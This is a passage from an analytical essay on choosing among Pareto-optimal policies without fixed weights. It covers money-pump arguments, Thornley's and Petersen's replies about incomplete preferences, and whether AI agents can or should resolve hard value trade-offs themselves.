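- A human decision each time, which is impractical for large numbers of decisions. It also treats what people choose as a guide to what they ought to choose.

Spizzirri concludes that multi-objective methods only defer commensuration.

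### Does every choice contain a hidden weighting?

Choosing B over D gives up landscape for commuter time. A weight would commit the planner to much more, because it also determines how they would respond to every other trade. Some weights will fit the choice of B however the planner made it. But if the planner chose B because of a weight, certain changes in the scores would have led them to choose differently.

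Suppose the planner's rule is to preserve at least 6 points of landscape and then save as much time as possible. The planner chooses B, which is also the best policy at any weight between 4/11 and 2/3. If B's landscape score fell to 5.9, the planner would choose C, which is not best at any weight, so a weight inferred from the first choice would not predict the second. B would still be best at weights from about 0.37 to 0.66, with D best below that range and A best above it.

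Spizzirri could reply that the hidden weighting need not be linear. But some utility function fits any choice from the Pareto front, so if nonlinear weightings count, every choice involves an implicit weighting by definition. The objection would then no longer show that the planner compared the objectives on a common scale.

### Five ways to choose

The table applies five methods to a planner who must choose one of the four undominated policies.

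| Method | Choice | Does it give a complete ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | Any of the four | No |
| Where there is no preference, take the cheapest to build | Depends on the costs | No |
| Require 4 points of time saved, then preserve the most landscape | C | Only among policies that meet the requirement |
| Put landscape first and use time to break ties | D | Yes |
| Deliberate until one policy seems better | Whichever the planner comes to prefer | Not necessarily |

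For a planner who judges policies by average scores, drawing lots can be worse than choosing a single policy. If all four have an equal chance, the averages are (5.25, 5.75), and B is better on both objectives. Drawing only between B and D avoids this, since no available policy dominates their mixtures. A planner who cares only about how each run turns out can include all four, because every run follows an undominated policy.

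An arbitrary choice does ignore the user's values if it is a random draw that includes policies the user would reject. For example, a planner who accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.5 prefers B to both A and C, so the draw should exclude A and C. Drawing at random between B and D respects every preference this planner has, though it may still be an inappropriate way to decide. Wang thinks that tossing a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but seems wrong for Sartre's student.

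A secondary criterion, such as construction cost, is less arbitrary but can make the planner's choices circular. Suppose that B costs €300 million, D €350 million and the slightly improved B+ €400 million. The same planner prefers B+ to B. They have no preference between D and either of the others, so they take the cheaper option in each pair, choosing D over B+ and B over D. The planner can avoid the circle by considering all three at once. They eliminate B because B+ is better, then choose D because it is cheaper than B+. So the criterion can settle a particular choice, but it doesn't produce a consistent ranking of the options.

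A threshold can come from something other than the planner's tastes, such as a promise to commuters or a legal limit. It requires no exchange rate between time and landscape, but it is rigid. A planner who insists on 4 points of time saved must reject a policy that saves 3.9, however much landscape it preserves. If the planner sets minimums on both objectives, say 4 for time and 6 for landscape, B and C both pass, and the planner still has to choose between them.

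Lexical priority gives a complete ranking without an exchange rate, since no saving in commuter time can compensate for any loss of landscape. This is a counterexample to the claim that a principled choice needs weights. But it is little use to a planner who is unwilling to give one objective absolute priority, and Wang notes that such orderings are unpopular in work on AI ethics.

Deliberation changes the planner's preferences rather than adding a rule. Wang agrees with Ruth Chang that people can go from having no preference to having one without learning new facts. The planner might decide that the region should be known for protecting its landscape, and so come to prefer D. The small-improvement test can show whether anything has changed, because the planner should now also choose D over B+.

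The new preference doesn't have to be a complete ranking. Suppose deliberation narrows the permissible weights from 0.3–0.5 to 0.3–0.34. D now beats B+ at every permissible weight, and the planner can rank all five original policies, which settles the choice they faced. But they still can't rank D against a policy at (2, 9), which is slightly worse than D at 0.3 and slightly better at 0.34.

### Can an agent do more than pick?

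Wang doubts that an AI agent could resolve a hard choice by deliberation. An agent that has found two options incomparable can easily pick one at random or by applying fixed weights, but Wang uses "resolve" only for coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes the agent itself. According to Wang, no known technology lets agents revise their objectives as people do, so even an agent that recognized hard choices could not resolve them. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem.

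Some learning systems already modify their own reward models, but Wang answers that people design, for their own purposes, the higher-level procedures that govern these changes. Wang assumes that this differs from human autonomy and does not try to prove it. A critic could say that a designed procedure might still produce a real preference. An agent that narrowed its permissible weights after considering reasons would have gone from no preference to a preference, which is the change Wang requires. The disagreement would then be about what counts as deliberation, and Wang gives no test for that.

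Even if agents could resolve hard choices, Wang is unsure that people should let them. An agent that can change its objectives might change them in dangerous ways, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. Some value trade-offs may also be for people to make, however capable the agent is. But Wang also argues that randomizing breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which weakens any case for holding the agent accountable. If people want to hold agents accountable for hard choices, the agents would have to resolve them. Wang admits that this is "a big 'if'", and the people who decided to use a lottery could still be accountable.

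Chang favours leaving hard choices to people, as decision support already does, for example in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022). The main argument for this is that the people with authority over a trade-off make it themselves. However, consulting them can be too slow, which is the main objection. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous.

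The speed objection applies to individual actions much more than to policies. Once the transport planner has chosen B, the system can follow it without asking again. In the liver-allocation study, each candidate policy was a complete rule for ranking patients, so policymakers could choose one rule instead of deciding about every organ. Choosing a policy once also weakens Spizzirri's objection that human decisions don't scale. People would still need to revisit the policy when circumstances change, but Spizzirri's main complaint is about systems whose values nobody updates.

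Spizzirri is right that the planner's choice doesn't prove that B ought to be chosen, but this is equally true of decisions made without an AI system. The planner's authority to decide doesn't depend on the system treating the decision as evidence of what is right. Leaving the choice to people doesn't guarantee deliberation either, because a busy planner may pick a policy without thinking it through.

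### Switching plans halfway

Choosing without weights is harder when there are several decisions in a row. Suppose that under plan P, the planner surveys a railway route, earning (0, 0), and then builds the railway, earning (10, 0). Under plan Q, the planner restores a wetland on the route, earning (0, 3), and then creates a nature reserve, earning (0, 7). The totals are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the same as for A and D. After the survey, the planner can still build the railway or create the reserve, but restoring the wetland rules out the railway.

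If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, the planner has no preference between the two plans and may start with the survey. At the second stage, they compare (10, 0) with (0, 7) and again have no preference, because the reserve has the higher utility at w = 0.4 (4.2 against 4) and the railway has the higher utility at w = 0.6 (6 against 2.8). If the planner now switches to the reserve, the total is (0, 7), although plan Q would have given (0, 10). Neither decision went against a preference, but together they led to a worse result than one available at the start.

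This can't happen to a planner who consistently applies one weight. They would choose the reserve at the second stage only if their weight was at most 7/17 (about 0.41). At any such weight, plan Q is better than anything they could do after the survey, so they would have started with Q.

Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump, because a trader could charge for each swap. They use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces a version of this example to Chang and points out that it is "non-forcing", meaning that the planner's preferences allow the switch to the reserve but don't require it.

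### Gustafsson's stronger money pump

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to close this gap in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a sequence of offers in which rational planning leads to a loss. The table adapts it to our planner, who starts with (0, 10) and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If the planner accepts | If the planner declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with (0, 9) | Receives offer 2 |
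| 2 | Ends with (0, 8) | Receives offer 3 |
| 3 | Ends with (10, 0) | Receives offer 4 |
| 4 | Ends with (9, 0) | Keeps (0, 10) |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, using a principle of precaution. If declining an offer might lead to something worse than accepting it, and can't lead to anything better, the planner should accept.

1. At offer 4, the planner has no preference between (9, 0) and (0, 10), so they might choose either.
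2. At offer 3, declining might therefore lead to (9, 0), which is worse than (10, 0). It can't lead to anything the planner prefers to (10, 0), so they should accept.
3. At offer 2, the choice is effectively between (0, 8) and (10, 0). The planner has no preference and might accept (0, 8).
4. At offer 1, declining might therefore lead to (0, 8), which is worse than (0, 9). It can't lead to anything the planner prefers to (0, 9), so they should accept.

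The planner ends with (0, 9), although they could have kept (0, 10) by declining every offer.

Gustafsson argues that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compares them, in response to the objection that nobody can have an opinion about every possible pair. A person could have a method for ranking options without storing the results, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answers the worry about limited memory, but a planner who has compared B and D carefully and still can't rank them seems to lack such a method.

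### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes avoiding these losses by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A planner who starts the survey has turned down (0, 10), so they can't choose (0, 7) afterwards and must build the railway.

The policy also stops Gustafsson's sequence. At offer 4, the planner has already turned down (10, 0), so they can't take (9, 0) and will keep (0, 10). At offer 3, they may therefore choose either (10, 0) or (0, 10). At offer 2, they have already turned down (0, 9), so they can't take (0, 8). Declining offer 1 can therefore lead only to (10, 0) or (0, 10), neither of which is worse than (0, 9), so the planner no longer has a reason to accept offer 1.

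Thornley argues that this policy never forces the planner to choose an option they like less than another one available at the time, provided the planner knows the offers in advance, predicts their own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy ruled out (0, 7) because it is worse than (0, 10), and the only other option was worse than (0, 7). By transitivity, that option would also be worse than (0, 10). Everything the survey could lead to would then be worse than plan Q, so the planner would never have started the survey.

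Gustafsson excludes such policies by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, which means that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Having turned down (10, 0) is then no reason to refuse (9, 0) later. The assumption has some appeal, since people often do well to ignore losses they can't recover, but Thornley's policy prevents a loss that the planner cares about instead of trying to recover one. It does this by using the past to choose between options that the planner's preferences leave open. Someone who already accepts incomplete preferences has little reason to give up that protection.

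A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, makes a broader version of the same reply. An agent can look at the whole sequence, choose a result that isn't a loss, and stick to the plan that leads there. The post applies this even to someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, though that person may have to choose something they like less at one of the steps. The planner without weights doesn't have to do this, because Thornley's policy never goes against the planner's preferences.

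### Would an agent gain by completing its preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it completes them. They imagine sharing a pizza, which they swap for another only if both of them prefer the new one.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
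| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose there is an even chance that David and John start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, or start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, so their average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, they end with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. The agreement makes them act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

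If the second situation is three times as likely as the first, accepting every swap would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the agreement. If the pair always swap mushroom for anchovy but swap anchovy for pepperoni only a third of the time, they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

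In a reply to the article, Thornley blames the original loss on the veto rule instead of the incomplete preferences. An agent could follow Thornley's Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Suppose a planner with permissible weights from 0.3 to 0.5 holds B and knows that they can swap it for D and then D for B+. Because B+ is better than B, they can make both swaps without deciding whether D is better or worse than B or B+.

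Wentworth objects that agents rarely know which trades will become available. Thornley replies that they can treat uncertain trades as gambles. If the planner expects a 50% chance to swap D for B+, and would take it, the swap from B to D has average scores of (3.6, 8.1). The planner has no preference between that and B, so either choice is acceptable. And an agent that doesn't foresee a trade can't regret missing it. Thornley concedes that a far-sighted designer might have reason to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences.

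The pizza example also shows why this dispute is hard to settle from behaviour. With even chances, accepting both swaps maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities for any weight on David's between 1/3 and 2/3. When an agent may randomize and judges policies by their averages, every undominated policy maximizes some such weighted sum. An agent that compares whole policies and avoids dominated ones will therefore look as if it had weights, even if it had none when it chose. Wentworth and Lorell are right that avoiding losses makes behaviour consistent with a weighting, but this doesn't show that the agent needed one to decide or that it would use the same one next time.

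### Whole plans and the worry about hidden completion

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule for choosing whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans still available, keeps those that its preferences allow, and discards any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen. The proofs cover agents that replan at every step and agents that predict their own later choices. They also cover uncertainty, but for agents that replan, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. A third kind of agent avoids the problem by committing to its original plan.

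Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, and calls this "trammelling". Once a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, since both directions were acceptable at the start. Petersen proves a limit on how far the apparent completion can go when the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, no apparent completion occurs.

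One comment on the article objects that the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling" into the first step. This describes the agent's behaviour accurately, because the initial choice of a plan can determine everything that follows. But it doesn't mean the agent acquired a ranking. If the mule faced the same choice again tomorrow, it could go to the water without having changed its mind.

Replies like these have influenced the wider debate about what AI systems should be like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. It suggests that designers could instead build tools whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function.

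### Keeping to a chosen policy

An agent can have difficulty following a policy even after the user has chosen one. Roijers, Röpke and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* that some algorithms return value vectors without storing the policies that produce them. After the user picks a vector, the agent has to work out at every step how to achieve it.

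In their example, the user picks (5, 5). The agent's first action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, it can get (10, 0) or (4, 4), and in the other, (0, 10) or (4, 4). If it keeps aiming for (5, 5), it will take (4, 4) in both states because that is the closest match. Its average is then (4, 4), which (5, 5) dominates. To average (5, 5), the agent has to take (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second. As with the switch from plan P to the reserve, each choice is undominated on its own, but together they give a dominated result.

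The agent therefore needs a separate target for each state it might reach next, and the average of these targets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must match what remains of the original vector. Finding these targets can require a large search. With 4 actions, 5 stored vectors for each action and 10 possible next states, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion. To avoid the full search, Roijers and colleagues propose that the agent run an approximate search at every step, or that the designer train a neural network on records of how the planning algorithm combined the vectors.

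An agent with a weight of 0.5 on each objective could find the right action in each state from the weights alone, without remembering which vector the user had picked. In the first state, (10, 0) has a utility of 5 and (4, 4) has a utility of 4. In the second, (0, 10) has a utility of 5 and (4, 4) again has 4.
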